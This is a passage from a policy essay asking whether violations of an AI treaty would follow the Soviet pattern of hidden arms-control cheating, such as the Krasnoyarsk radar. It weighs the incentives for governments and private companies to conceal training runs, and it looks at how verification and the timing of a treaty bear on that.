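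The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build, long enough for American satellites to find it, but the training run in the weather centre would be over before most governments had drafted a complaint. Scher and colleagues would give a government five days to answer an accusation, and even that might be too slow. Harack and colleagues also assume, to be cautious, that a developer can split a large run among data centres in different places with little loss of efficiency, whereas the radar had to be in one place.

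### Is the Soviet pattern likely?

The best argument for expecting the Soviet pattern to recur with AI is that the incentives would be similar. A lawful site would cost more and take longer, and inspectors would be watching. The people running the project would know far more about it than the leaders who had signed the agreement. Leaders would approve budgets full of computing projects, much as the Politburo approved lists of radars and satellites. If AI becomes as important to armies as Harack and colleagues assume, the work would also move into institutions where secrecy is normal and regulators have little power. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that companies and governments both already have reasons to restrict information about what they are doing.

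The main argument against it is that leaders would have more reason to fear cheating by their own side. Brezhnev had no reason to think that an extra radar in Siberia would hurt his own country. Governments would sign a strict AI agreement only if they thought that uncontrolled AI might kill their own citizens, and Finke assumes that they would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A leader with that fear would have good reason to look for cheating at home. But the fear might not reach a deputy minister with a spare-parts problem, who could sincerely, and perhaps correctly, think that his small model was harmless.

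Private ownership of AI companies is another reason to doubt that violations would follow the Soviet pattern, though that ownership may not last. Companies would have their own motive to cheat, and Harack argues that safety rules need verification partly so that nobody can secretly break them for a competitive advantage. A company that did so would be hiding from its own government, which would be better placed than foreigners to catch it. The case would be closer to the Soviet pattern if the government learned of the breach and decided that the illegal model was too useful to give up.

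Governments could also build the models themselves. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large secret state-run AI facilities exist today, but they want an early agreement partly because they think this may change as governments realize how superintelligence would affect their power. A treaty signed before such facilities exist would mainly have to control companies, while a later one would need the consent of ministries and armed forces that already had secret facilities to hide, as the Biological Weapons Convention did in 1972.
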